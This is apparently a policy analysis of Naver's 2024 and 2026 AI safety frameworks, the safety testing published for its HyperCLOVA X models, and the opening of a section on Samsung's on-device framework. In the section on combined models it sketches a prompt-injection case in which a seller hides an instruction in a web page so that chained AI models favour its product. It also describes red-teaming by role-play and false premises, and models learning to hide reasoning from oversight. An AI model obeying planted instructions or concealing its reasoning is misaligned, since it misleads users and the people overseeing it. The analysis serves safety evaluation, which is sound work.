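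Paragraph IV, on stopping, is hard to apply without thresholds. Naver's rule for withholding deployment is part of the matrix and therefore covers misuse. The scale has no equivalent rule. If a quarterly evaluation found signs that people were losing control of a system, Naver's staff would have no specified next step beyond the general route to the board. The framework also has no provision for halting development. This matters most for loss of control, because a system could escape human influence inside the company before it is deployed.

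The record on mitigations, the subject of paragraph III, is better but patchy. Naver restricts access, keeps special-use capabilities out of general products and updates HyperCLOVA X for safety. It also uses three datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which address sensitive questions and social bias in a Korean context. These help make a chatbot less prejudiced, but they were not designed to stop anyone from developing a weapon. The framework does not mention protecting unreleased model weights, which the Commitments give as an example of a mitigation. METR compared twelve policies in December 2025 and found that all except Naver's covered weight security. Naver may well guard its weights closely, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

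Naver's framework meets Paragraph I of the Commitments, on assessing risk, reasonably well on timing. Naver commits to assessing risks at every stage from development to deployment, has a schedule and takes account of how people will use a system. But the framework does not specify what an evaluation measures or whether it takes place before, during or after training, and it names no test for loss of control. It also does not provide for outside evaluators, which the Commitments say companies should consider "as appropriate".

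Paragraph V commits signatories to investing in better methods. Naver promises to keep improving its framework and to develop benchmarks for culture-specific risks, but it does not mention research into measuring severe risks. Its monitoring after release does meet the paragraph's commitment to continuing checks on mitigations.

The framework comes closest to meeting paragraph VI, on accountability, because it names who handles a concern at each stage:

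1. The Future AI Center brings together teams from across the company to discuss risks.
2. A risk management working group decides which of these to report to the board.
3. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Naver set up the Future AI Center in January 2024, directly under its chief executive. Ha Jung-woo, who had announced Naver's invitation to Bletchley, led it with a team of about 100, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The chain reaches the top of the company, which is a strength, but its middle step is weak because the board hears only about the risks that the working group passes on. The framework sets no criteria or deadline for that choice, and it does not give the Future AI Center the power to stop a release while the working group and the board decide. In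 the Korean text, Naver is still building this structure, whereas the English text presents it as complete.

Publishing the framework was a step towards transparency, the subject of paragraph VII, but Naver did not promise to publish its evaluation results or share confidential ones with the South Korean government. The nearest thing is a plan to work closely with AI safety institutes in Korea and abroad, which appears in "Looking Ahead", the part missing from the August 2024 version.

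On the role of outsiders, covered by paragraph VIII, Naver lists user feedback and research partnerships with Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university. It also describes a red-teaming event in April 2024 at which participants tried to draw harmful answers from AI models in seven areas, which included discrimination and cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. These activities all concern the models. Naver does not say whether anyone outside the company helps judge the framework or checks that Naver follows it, so it meets only part of the paragraph.

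## What Naver changed in its 2026 framework

Naver's second framework, ASF 2.0, is dated 7 July 2026, and the company presented it the next day at the AI Safety Seoul Forum. Naver (2026) describes it as "service-centered". The 2024 framework focused on whether people could lose control of an AI system or misuse it to do great harm, while ASF 2.0 focuses mainly on what could go wrong in everyday products such as search and shopping. It adds a dedicated safety body and a fuller process for checking those products. But it drops the 2024 framework's loss-of-control category, fixed schedule of evaluations and rule against deploying a dangerous system.

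### The case for looking at services

Naver gives three reasons for the new direction. The first is its commercial strategy, "On-Service AI", which *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) describes as building AI into Naver's existing search, shopping, local and content services. The second is that a service now often combines several models, large and small, some from other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large language model typically handled every request. The third is the change in law and policy, especially the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026.

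Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, argued at the forum that making one model safe was no longer enough, and that Naver also had to work out "how to safely design and operate services used by tens of millions of people". The same model carries different risks in search, shopping and weather, according to *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증*, a September 2026 article in the business daily 이데일리. Suppose a model invents a plausible detail once in every thousand answers. A test of the model alone would find the same error rate whatever the service, but a shopper might get a coat in the wrong colour, while a hiker checking the weather might be told that a storm has passed when it hasn't.

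Combining models creates another problem that testing them separately can miss. For example, one model might summarise sellers' web pages while another uses the summaries to choose what to buy. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction in its page telling AI systems to prefer its product. The first model might copy the instruction into its summary and the second might obey it, even though each had passed its own tests. The 2024 framework did not cover combined models or models that Naver gets from elsewhere.

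There is a good argument for assessing services, but it doesn't justify ending separate assessments of models. If a model contains information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so does every product that uses it. Naver also makes models for others to use, including one for drones and tactical vehicles, and in these cases it is hard to say what "the service" is or whether Naver would be running it.

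Naver's ASF 2.0 applies to teams that develop models as well as those that run services, and the company's safety centre is supposed to cover everything "from the model to the service". But each of the framework's main tools starts from a service, so the framework has no set procedure for a powerful new model that has no planned service yet.

### Nine kinds of risk

Naver sorts risks by who could be harmed and what they could lose. It lists three "subjects of protection" (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three "protected values" (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver gives no examples for the nine resulting combinations, so the examples below are hypothetical.

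| | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | Someone uses a chatbot's advice to attack other people | Unclear |
| Economic value | A shopping assistant steers a customer to a fraudulent seller | Criminals use AI-written messages to cheat people who never used the service | An AI summary takes readers away from the publisher whose work it draws on |
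| Unjust discrimination | A service gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect | An AI-written article spreads a false stereotype about a minority | Unclear |

Naver doesn't define the ecosystem, though the term presumably covers businesses such as sellers and publishers. Naver's diagram includes the two unclear cells, but its explanation mentions the ecosystem only in connection with economic value. The explanation applies the protection of life to "users and the public" and the protection from discrimination to "any person".

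The nine cells develop the misuse category of the 2024 framework and cover far more everyday harm than it did. They could still cover severe harm, such as a biological attack, which would fall under harm to the life and physical safety of members of society. But bad advice that led a driver to injure a pedestrian would fall under the same heading. The taxonomy sorts harms by victim and type of loss, not by how many people are harmed, so Naver has to identify severe risks with its next tool, the impact matrix.

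Loss of control, which Naver defined in 2024 as the severe disempowerment of humanity, fits the taxonomy less well. People could in principle be alive, prosperous and equally treated but have no influence over the AI systems that ran their society, and the three protected values would not cover that loss. Many accounts of how people might lose control involve deaths, which the taxonomy would cover, but a warning would be of little use by then.

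### The impact matrix

Naver uses an "AI Impact Assessment Matrix" to decide how much care a service needs. It first asks whether the service is in a "special domain", an area where the AI Basic Act recognises "high-impact AI" (roughly, AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights). Everything else is in the general domain, which Naver divides by whether a service's scope of use is broad or narrow. Naver also judges whether the impact on the protected people and values would be high or low.

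| Service | Naver's label | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up safety measures in advance, suited to the service and the domain |
| General domain, high expected impact | Notable risk | Sets up safety measures in advance, allowing for use across many purposes |
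| General domain, narrow scope and low impact | Low risk | Sets up suitable safety measures, then responds to problems and improves the service after launch |

These four rows follow Naver's written explanation, which does not quite match its table. The table rates general services by scope alone, as Notable if broad and Low if narrow. Under the explanation, which also uses impact, a narrow service with a high impact should count as Notable rather than Low, and a broad service with a low impact has no clear label. Naver probably treats breadth as a sign of impact, since it notes that a service's impact may change as its scope expands.

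The bigger problem is that Naver doesn't define "high" impact. It gives no number of people, amount of money or type of injury that would move a service from one column to the other. Two careful employees could label the same service differently, and an outsider couldn't tell which had applied the framework correctly. The 2024 matrix had the same weakness in its "need for safety guardrails".

### Classifying AI Shopping Agent

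Naver names AI Shopping Agent among the services that led it to rewrite the framework, but ASF 2.0 does not state how Naver classifies it. The service most likely belongs to the general domain, because shopping is not an obvious case of high-impact AI. That could change if, for example, the agent began deciding which customers could buy on credit.

The agent's scope is probably narrow. Naver doesn't say whether scope means the number of users or the number of purposes, but its table links broad scope to "use across diverse purposes", and this agent serves one purpose, even if many people use it.

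The impact is harder to judge. After a poor recommendation, the buyer usually loses a little money and has to return something. But the agent could also recommend a faulty battery charger, or a food supplement that interacts badly with the buyer's medicine. It could also hurt honest sellers by ranking their goods unfairly. If Naver considers these harms unlikely or easy to fix, the service is Low risk. Naver would then set up measures suited to shopping, such as filters for unsafe goods, launch the service, and correct faults as customers reported them.

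If Naver judges the impact to be high, perhaps because the agent can now make payments, the label becomes Notable. Naver would then have to set up safety measures suited to the higher risk before launch. In practice, the two labels may differ very little, because Naver also sets up safety measures for a Low-risk service before moving on to post-launch work.

Naver would run a "safety evaluation" whatever the label, to check whether the agent works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate answers. Naver uses the results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards". ASF 2.0 does not set out those standards or specify what happens to a service that fails. The evaluations continue after launch and draw on user complaints and suggestions.

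Naver also promises to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and to mark realistic output that might mislead them. 정 reports in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* that Naver has put such notices in AI Shopping Agent and its weather service. The Commitments list such labelling among their best practices.

AI Tab, a conversational search service, is a clearer case of broad scope. It recommends products and places and directs people to shopping and booking. It had more than four million users about two months after its trial launch in April 2026, according to 박 in *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개*. Because people can ask it about almost anything, Naver would have more reason to classify it as Notable than Low.

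### Who applies the framework

CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations) is the process that takes a service through these steps, from planning to evaluation after launch. Naver has run the original CHEC, which dealt only with ethics, since 2022. At a UN event in Geneva in December 2024, the Naver lawyer Park Woo Chul said CHEC was meant to stop ethical principles from becoming "mere platitudes". According to Naver (2024), the people running CHEC talked with service managers from the planning stage onwards instead of inspecting a finished product.

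Consulting early makes sense because a team that has not yet built a payment function can easily add a step where the customer confirms each purchase, whereas a team about to launch may resist. But the effect of a consultation depends on what happens when the service team and the safety centre disagree, and ASF 2.0 contains no rule for that. It describes CHEC 2.0 as guidance for service teams and collaboration with the safety centre, and does not give the centre the power to stop a launch.

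Lee reported that Naver used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab at every stage from design to launch. AI Tab's trial version came out three months before the framework, so Naver must have been using some form of the process well before July. That would count in Naver's favour, because it suggests the framework describes work already under way, though the account comes from Naver itself.

Responsibility for safety has three layers:

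1. The teams that plan and run services, along with those that develop models, apply ASF 2.0 in their daily work.
2. The AI Safety Center guides, trains and supports them. It belongs to the organisation of the chief corporate responsibility officer, which also includes the risk management working group.
3. The board of directors, through its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

In March 2026, Naver created the AI Safety Center, headed by Won Sung-jae. The Future AI Center, which coordinated safety work under the 2024 framework, was also responsible for advancing Naver's AI technology, The Asia Business Daily reported when that center opened. The same people therefore had reason both to push a system forward and to hold it back. The new centre removes that conflict by working only on safety. Naver also promises to keep it independent, but reports no budget or staff numbers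 that would show how much it can do.

ASF 2.0 keeps the working group between the service teams and the board but still doesn't describe how a concern gets from that group to the board. An employee who thought a service was too dangerous to launch would know which bodies existed, but not which had to act or how soon.

### The two versions compared

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially frontier AI | AI services |
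| Loss of control | A separate category with its own scale | No category |
| Misuse | A separate category | Developed into nine kinds of risk to people and businesses |
| Example of a severe risk | Biochemical weapons | None |
| When Naver evaluates | Every three months, and after a sixfold increase in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Restricting access | Special-purpose systems only for authorised users | No specific rule |
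| Withholding deployment | Until Naver has reduced the risk; not at all in the most serious case | No rule |
| Outside and combined models | No provision | Covered |
| Dedicated safety body | None; the Future AI Center also developed technology | The AI Safety Center |
| After launch | Monitoring | Safety evaluations, user feedback and improvement |
| Outside experts | Research partners | Independent advice on evaluations and important decisions |
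| Public reporting | No promise of regular reports | Regular reports on safety work |

Some of the changes are smaller than Naver's presentation suggests. *네이버, AI 안전성 체계 ‘ASF 2.0’ 공개…서비스 중심 관리*, a July article in the newspaper 아시아투데이, reported that Naver had replaced a single performance-based standard with criteria covering context, use and impact. This is a fair description of the old scale for loss of control, but the old matrix already included a system's purpose. The current Korean copy of the 2024 framework (Naver, 2024) also defines "AI systems" as both models and services. Monitoring after launch isn't new either, though ASF 2.0 covers it in more detail.

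Naver's removal of its rule against deployment matters most for the Commitments. In 2024, Naver's matrix prohibited deployment in its worst cell. That cell now requires Naver to assess the service before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. The change is partly excusable because the two cells cover somewhat different things. A tool that helps doctors read scans could belong to the new High-risk cell, and a blanket ban on such tools would be foolish. But a tool that would design a nerve agent on request needs its own rule, and Naver dropped the one it had when it wrote ASF 2.0.

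Naver has not promised to withhold a service that fails its evaluation, though it may well do so. The Commitments call for both thresholds and a rule for stopping. The 2024 framework had only a rule on deployment, and ASF 2.0 has neither thresholds nor a rule for stopping.

ASF 2.0 comes closer to the Commitments on outside involvement. Naver now seeks advice from independent experts on its safety evaluations and on "key decision-making processes". The outside work it described in 2024 covered its models and services, not its governance. Naver doesn't name the experts or promise to publish their advice. In October, 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, described Naver as combining its own evaluations with outside verification. Naver promises less than that in ASF 2.0, because it can take experts' advice without letting them check its work.

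### Did Naver explain what it dropped?

By signing the Commitments, Naver promised to explain any change of approach publicly. It partly kept this promise by publishing the new framework with three reasons for its direction, but it didn't mention that it had dropped the earlier framework's loss-of-control category, evaluation schedule and deployment rule.

The three reasons also do little to justify the omissions. The growing use of several models might explain why Naver dropped the sixfold trigger, because it often cannot know how much computing another company used to train a model. But Naver could have kept the trigger for the models it still trains itself, and it was reportedly working on one with 500 billion parameters in June 2026. The AI Basic Act explains why Naver's matrix now has a special domain, but it does not justify dropping voluntary promises on matters such as loss of control.

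Naver's business strategy is, if anything, a reason to keep watching for loss of control. The closing part of ASF 2.0 describes AI services that "autonomously reason and act" within limits set by the user, and gives AI Shopping Agent as an example of the agents Naver is introducing. A shopping assistant is very far from being able to disempower humanity, but it is odd to drop the category for AI escaping human control just as products are moving from answering questions to acting. Naver does promise to look for risks "that need to be newly defined", so it could bring the category back.

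Naver may have decided that loss of control was too remote or speculative for a product company to manage, though it has not publicly given this as the reason for the change. That position is respectable, and some AI researchers would agree with it. Won came close to it in September, when he said that AI safety was moving beyond theoretical discussion and that companies now had to deal with it concretely in real services, as 정 reported. But he didn't apply the point to loss of control.

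The July reports in the Korean press by Lee, 박 and 아시아투데이 all present ASF 2.0 as an expansion of the earlier framework. All three quote Song, but none quotes an outside expert or mentions that anything had been removed. The September coverage was about Naver's first progress report under ASF 2.0, which divides the nine kinds of risk into 110 items.

### Does the 2024 framework still apply?

Naver has not made clear whether ASF 2.0 replaces its 2024 framework. Naver calls the older framework "ASF Beta", which suggests a trial version that the finished one replaces. Lee called ASF 2.0 an updated version, and 박 contrasted how Naver used to assess AI with how it would do so from now on. But ASF 2.0 does not say that Naver has withdrawn the 2024 text.

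The old framework is also still on Naver's website, in Korean and English, with no notice that it is out of date. The English copy, Naver (2024), lists the AI Safety Center as its manager. This might mean that the centre still treats the framework as current policy, but only if Naver added the name in July or later.

The 2024 text and ASF 2.0 could not both apply in full. If a special-purpose system has a high need for guardrails and a high expected impact, the 2024 text bars Naver from deploying it, while under ASF 2.0 Naver would assess it, launch it and keep evaluating it. The documents also assign different bodies to coordinate safety work. Naver could sensibly keep the old scale for loss of control and use ASF 2.0 for everything else, but it has not announced that it will.

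Naver could clarify whether its 2024 framework still applies with a sentence on its website. If the framework has lapsed, Naver no longer has a published procedure for loss of control or a published rule for withholding a system that is too dangerous to release. If it still applies, Naver is still committed to the quarterly evaluations it described in 2024.

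## What Naver has shown of safety testing on HyperCLOVA X

Naver published its most detailed safety results for HyperCLOVA X in April 2024, a month before it joined the Commitments and two months before it released its first framework. Its later models are more capable, but their technical reports contain much less about safety.

### The models and the evidence that came with them

Four technical reports cover the main releases. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes HCX-L, then the most powerful model in the family, and the lighter HCX-S. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) introduces a model that can reason step by step before it answers. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (January 2026) covers a reasoning model that can also read images and use software tools, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (January 2026) covers one that takes in and produces text, images and sound.

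| Model | Report | Size | Weights | Safety evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX-L and HCX-S | April 2024 | Not given | Closed | Scores for toxicity, social bias and resistance to attack |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | June 2025 | Not given | Closed, with a smaller open version planned | A sentence on methods and a warning; no scores in the main text |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | January 2026 | 32 billion parameters | Open | Brief references to ethics guidelines and harmlessness; no scores in the main text |
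| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | January 2026 | 8 billion parameters | Open | No safety test among the evaluations listed in the introduction |

By June 2025 Naver had also released the weights of at least two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model for drones and tactical vehicles followed in June 2026.

### How the Korean datasets work

Naver says it applies three Korean datasets to HyperCLOVA X. SQuARe pairs sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. KoSBi contains sentences about social groups, labelled safe or unsafe. KoBBQ is a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, adapted from an American test called BBQ. A Korean version is necessary because a model that has learned to avoid American stereotypes may still repeat Korean ones.

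Each KoBBQ item is a short story followed by a question. In an invented example, two new employees, one from a famous university in Seoul and one from a small provincial college, each wrote a report. The question is which of them made mistakes, and the model can choose the Seoul graduate, the provincial graduate or "unknown". The story doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the provincial graduate has probably relied on a stereotype.

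A second version of the story adds that the Seoul graduate got the figures wrong, which makes that graduate the right answer. This version detects models that give the stereotyped answer despite the evidence, and models that have learned to answer "unknown" to everything.

These tests are useful for a company whose chatbot is used by millions of Koreans. But they measure prejudice and tact, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model could help someone with weapons or whether people could lose control of it.

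### What Naver found in April 2024

For KoBBQ, Naver drew 1,000 items from a set of 2,280, expanded them threefold and tried five versions of the instructions, making 15,000 prompts. HCX-L answered 73.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly, but HCX-S only 39.5 per cent. The best of the other companies' models, Qwen1.5 7B, scored 42.7 per cent, and guessing would give about 33 per cent.

The mistakes were lopsided. Naver also reported a bias score for the ambiguous questions, which is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. For HCX-L it was 19.7 percentage points. If every wrong answer named one of the two people in the story, the two shares follow from simple arithmetic:

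stereotyped + counter-stereotyped = 26.3

stereotyped − counter-stereotyped = 19.7

So about 23 per cent of HCX-L's answers followed the stereotype and about 3 per cent went against it. The same calculation gives 45 and 15 per cent for HCX-S. HCX-L made far fewer errors, but most of them followed the stereotype.

Other tests gave a more mixed picture. SOLAR and EEVE, which appear in the table, are open models with about 11 billion parameters each.

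| Test | HCX-L | HCX-S | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of 500 English prompts | 0.4% | 1.4% | SOLAR, 0.2% |
| Toxic continuations of 1,000 Korean prompts | 0.5% | 2.4% | EEVE, 0% |
| Correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, in English | 85.4% | 58.3% | SOLAR, 91.7% |
| Correct answers to ambiguous KoBBQ questions | 73.7% | 39.5% | Qwen1.5 7B, 42.7% |
| Average safety rating by red-teamers, from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe) | 3.82 | 4.21 | GPT-4, 4.23 |
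| Successful attacks in 305 adversarial dialogues | 7.42% | 5.93% | None reported |

In the toxicity tests, the model completes a sentence or comment from its first half, and an automatic scorer called Perspective rates the result. Naver offered two explanations for its weaker Korean results. Perspective tends to give Korean text a higher toxicity score than English text with the same content, and the models that scored better had often ignored the context or written bad Korean. The first explanation can't account for why other models scored better, since Perspective graded them all. The second might, because a sentence that makes no sense is unlikely to be insulting.

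The human ratings came from 339 conversations, totaling 1,695 turns, in which Naver's red-teamers attacked the models and compared their replies. HCX-S did about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. HCX-L was more capable than HCX-S but less safe, both in these ratings and in the separate set of 305 dialogues, which Naver translated and adapted from red-teaming data published by Anthropic. Roughly one attack in 13 succeeded against HCX-L. Because the more capable model was less safe, there is good reason to test each new model rather than rely on results from a weaker one.

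The score that reached the newspapers was a different one. Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported that HyperCLOVA X had scored 67.32 for harmlessness, the highest of the models compared and six or seven points above Meta's LLaMA 2. Naver calculated it as

harmlessness = truthfulness × (1 − toxicity)

where truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. HCX-L scored 69.52 for truthfulness and 0.0317 for toxicity, and 69.52 × 0.9683 is 67.32. Every model in the comparison had a toxicity between about 0.03 and 0.055, so toxicity could hardly change the order. HCX-L would still have come first with LLaMA 2's toxicity. The "safety" score was therefore mostly a measure of whether the model repeated common myths.

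All these results come from Naver itself, and most of the rival models in the toxicity and bias tests were fairly small. But Naver also published scores on which its models did worse than rivals, which makes the other results easier to believe.

### Red-teaming inside and outside the company

Asia Business Daily reported that Naver has had a red team for its language models since the first half of 2021. One of the team's sample prompts asked whether the model was curious what would happen if someone sprayed hydrochloric acid on passers-by. HyperCLOVA X declined to answer.

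*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* describes how the team turns such attacks into training data:

1. An annotator chooses a topic, such as illegal activities, and a method, such as role-play or a false premise, and attacks several versions of HyperCLOVA X at once.
2. The annotator scores each reply for harmlessness and gives it an overall score, which favours the more helpful of two equally safe replies.
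3. If no reply earns a perfect score, the annotator writes a better one. Naver uses this reply to train the model directly, and the scores to teach it which replies people prefer.
4. The conversation continues from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

Continuing from the worst reply makes sense, because a patient attacker would do the same. Naver also asks annotators to offer safe information or an alternative where they can, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

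Naver bases this work on nine categories of forbidden content, including hate, stereotypes, misinformation, breach of copyright and pretending to be human. Help with a weapon would presumably come under "harmful content", which covers advice on criminal and dangerous behaviour, but Naver doesn't list biological, chemical or cyber weapons separately. Its red-teamers may have asked about nerve agents many times, but readers can't tell from the published averages. Nor could readers detect a serious failure on a few such questions, because the results would be averaged with those from hundreds of milder ones.

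On 11 April 2024, the science ministry hosted the Generative AI Red Team Challenge, where about 700 members of the public looked for weaknesses in models from four Korean companies: Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and FortyTwoMaru. They tested for seven kinds of problem, which Naver lists as human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules).

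Seven hundred outsiders will find problems that a company's own staff miss, and cyberattacks are one of the severe risks that AI companies usually test for. But neither Naver's account nor Asia Business Daily's includes results, so it is unclear how many attacks succeeded against HyperCLOVA X, whether any of those would have helped a real hacker, or what Naver changed afterwards. Also, an amateur who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email has not tested whether the model could help someone break into a power station.

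In August 2024, two months after publishing its framework, Naver wrote in a post that it was "regularly testing in 14 areas". It named five of them (hate speech, violence, biased information, factual inaccuracies and copyright infringement) and included no scores.

### Less safety evidence for stronger models

Naver's June 2025 reasoning model was the first major HyperCLOVA X model it documented in a technical report after adopting the framework. The report, *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, covers safety training in one sentence, which mentions filtered data, red-teaming, "refusal sampling" and "policy tuning". Elsewhere Naver says it used another AI model to score some of the training examples for helpfulness and safety, and removed those with low scores. The report ends with a warning that the model may still produce toxic, biased or otherwise harmful text, but doesn't give a rate.

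The main text of *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* has even less about safety testing. Naver states that it trained the model in line with its AI ethics guidelines "for enhanced safety", and that one stage of training was meant to improve harmlessness along with creativity and other qualities. The only safety-related measurement concerns privacy. Naver had AI models rewrite sentences that contained personal information, which cut the share of that information remaining in its training text from 89.28 to 0.13 per cent.

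When Naver trained both reasoning models on human preferences, it graded only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Naver doesn't present this as relevant to safety, but many safety researchers favour it because a model penalised for alarming reasoning may learn to hide it. However, the reasoning may contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. Anyone who runs the open 32B model can read both, so a safety test should cover both.

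The 32B model also gained abilities that the 2024 tests could not have covered. Naver trained it as an agent that uses software tools to work through tasks in many steps, and its software-engineering exercises took 40 turns on average. It completed 21.8 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 10 per cent for EXAONE 4.0, LG's model of the same size. People use these skills both to repair computer systems and to break into them. A test for help with cyberattacks would therefore have been more useful for this model than for any earlier one, but the main text doesn't report one.

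### How capable the models are

Naver's figures show that HyperCLOVA X has performed best in Korean. In 2024, HCX-L averaged 81.4 on two Korean tests, compared with 72.0 for GPT-4, and 53.4 on two English tests, compared with 62.1 for GPT-4. A version of the 2025 model that could read images scored 46.4 per cent on science and mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 40.3 per cent, and its reasoning model o1 scored 50.9 per cent.

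The 32B model scored 89 to 92 on the mathematics paper of the latest entrance exam, which would have put it in the top 4 per cent of candidates, but Naver had it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. On HAE-RAE, a test of Korean language and culture, the model scored 87.4 to EXAONE's 64.3.

Naver also compared it with GPT-5.1 on Tau², a test in which the model has to help a simulated customer. Naver treated GPT-5.1 as an example of a strong frontier model.

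| Type of customer service | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Retail | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Telecoms | 65.1 | 80.9 |

GPT-4.1 played the customer in these runs. When GPT-5.1 played the customer instead, the 32B model's telecoms score rose to 92.3, ahead of GPT-5.1's 81.2, but it still trailed in the other two areas. Changing the model that plays the customer can move a score by 27 points, so small differences on this test don't mean much.

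These results are impressive for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they don't put it level with the strongest models of the time, and OpenAI has since released better ones. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Naver. One exception is a 2024 finding, cited in Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, from the developers of KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions. They found that HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 on the questions specific to Korea, but knowledge of Korean law and history is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a weapon.

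### Open weights can't be recalled

Naver released the 32B and 8B models under its own licence, which permits commercial use on certain conditions. Such a licence may deter a company that worries about being sued, but it won't do much to stop an anonymous fraudster who has already downloaded a model.

Once the weights are public, Naver can't take them back, monitor how people use them or limit them to approved users. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The 2024 framework relied on monitoring for low-risk systems and on restricted access for some riskier ones, and neither works for a model that people run on their own machines. Naver therefore has to judge the risks correctly before release, so the shortage of published safety tests is more worrying for the open models than for the closed ones.

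There is still a decent case for releasing them. The two releases probably added little danger on weapons, because someone who wanted help in English with chemistry or computer code already had other open models. In Naver's tests, EXAONE scored 89.9 on MMLU, a broad English test of knowledge, slightly above the 32B model's 87.7. Open weights also let independent researchers run the safety tests that Naver hasn't published.

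That argument is weaker in Korean, where HyperCLOVA X has the advantage. A model that writes natural Korean and understands Korean institutions is more useful to someone who wants to cheat Korean pensioners. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* describes a model that can also speak. Its speech decoder uses a reference recording to give the output the characteristics of a particular speaker. This is a normal way to build a speech system, but it could also help a caller impersonate a pensioner's grandson. Naver could test how convincing the imitation would be.

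### Looking for traces of the 2024 framework

If Naver used its framework on HyperCLOVA X, the company's publications about the models might show some sign of it. The table covers Naver's two 2024 documents on AI safety, the April 2024 report, and the main text of the reports on the two reasoning models. "Absent" means only that these documents contain no sign of a step, which Naver may have taken without publishing anything about it. The April 2024 report predates the framework, so it can show what Naver was already doing but not whether the company followed the framework.

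| Step | What Naver has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier AI every three months | "Regular" red-teaming in 14 areas; no quarterly result | Regular testing asserted; quarterly results absent |
| Evaluate again after a sixfold rise in performance | Nothing | Absent |
| Test for loss of control | Nothing | Absent |
| Classify a model in the misuse matrix | Nothing | Absent |
| Delay or withhold a risky model | No example | Absent |
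| Test for biological or chemical misuse | No separate test | Absent |
| Test for cyber misuse | One of seven areas in the April 2024 challenge | Event documented; results absent |
| Apply the Korean datasets | KoBBQ scores from April 2024; no scores for SQuARe or KoSBi | KoBBQ documented; the other two asserted |
| Update HyperCLOVA X for safety | Descriptions of red-teaming and safety training | Method documented in 2024; later work asserted |
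| Monitor models after release | A statement that Naver watches for new risks and updates its categories | Asserted |

The documented steps all concern ordinary chatbot safety, and Naver was taking them before it had a framework. No documentation shows Naver carrying out the steps that the framework added, such as the quarterly cycle, the sixfold trigger and the matrix. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*, which covers Naver's December 2024 presentation at the United Nations, describes the framework and other policies but no test carried out under them.

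The sixfold trigger is the easiest step to check from outside, at least roughly. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), the first stage of training for the 32B model took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2025 model trained on about 7 trillion tokens in its first two stages. Naver hasn't published its size, but compared it with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, which it called similar in size. If it had 14 billion, those two stages took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, half as many as the first stage of the 32B model. If it had 32 billion, they took slightly more than that first stage. Naver doesn't give the length of the 32B model's later stages, but they would have needed an enormous amount of compute to make the increase sixfold. The 32B model therefore probably didn't trigger an extra evaluation, in which case the lack of one wouldn't be a lapse.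 Quarterly evaluations would still have been due if Naver counted the model as frontier AI.

In June 2026, Naver Cloud was developing a 500-billion-parameter successor. If it used all its parameters for every token and trained on the same 6 trillion tokens, it would need about 16 times as much computing as the 32B model's first stage. A design that activates only some of the parameters would need less, but it would still exceed the sixfold mark if more than 192 billion were active. How Naver handles this model should show whether the company still regards the trigger as binding.

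Under ASF 2.0, the evidence should come from Naver's regular progress reports. 이데일리's headline about the first report put the number of checks at 10,000, or about 90 for each of the 110 risks if spread evenly. Those figures suggest serious effort, but the number of services that failed a check, and whether Naver delayed a launch because of it, would be better evidence of how much the framework constrains the company.

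## Samsung's on-device AI Safety Framework of 2025

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* at the Paris summit in February 2025, just in time to meet the Commitments' deadline. The document is five pages long and undated, so readers can't tell whether the company has revised it since. It covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or appliance rather than in a data centre. Samsung wrote it because consumer electronics increasingly contain such AI, and intends it to protect users' privacy, make the systems reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks.

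Samsung's framework is about whether the AI in devices such as phones and refrigerators behaves properly and can withstand hacking, whereas Naver's first framework dealt with the disempowerment of humanity. Samsung's consists of two processes, one for managing data and models and one for testing models, and four components that support them.

### Keeping records and testing models

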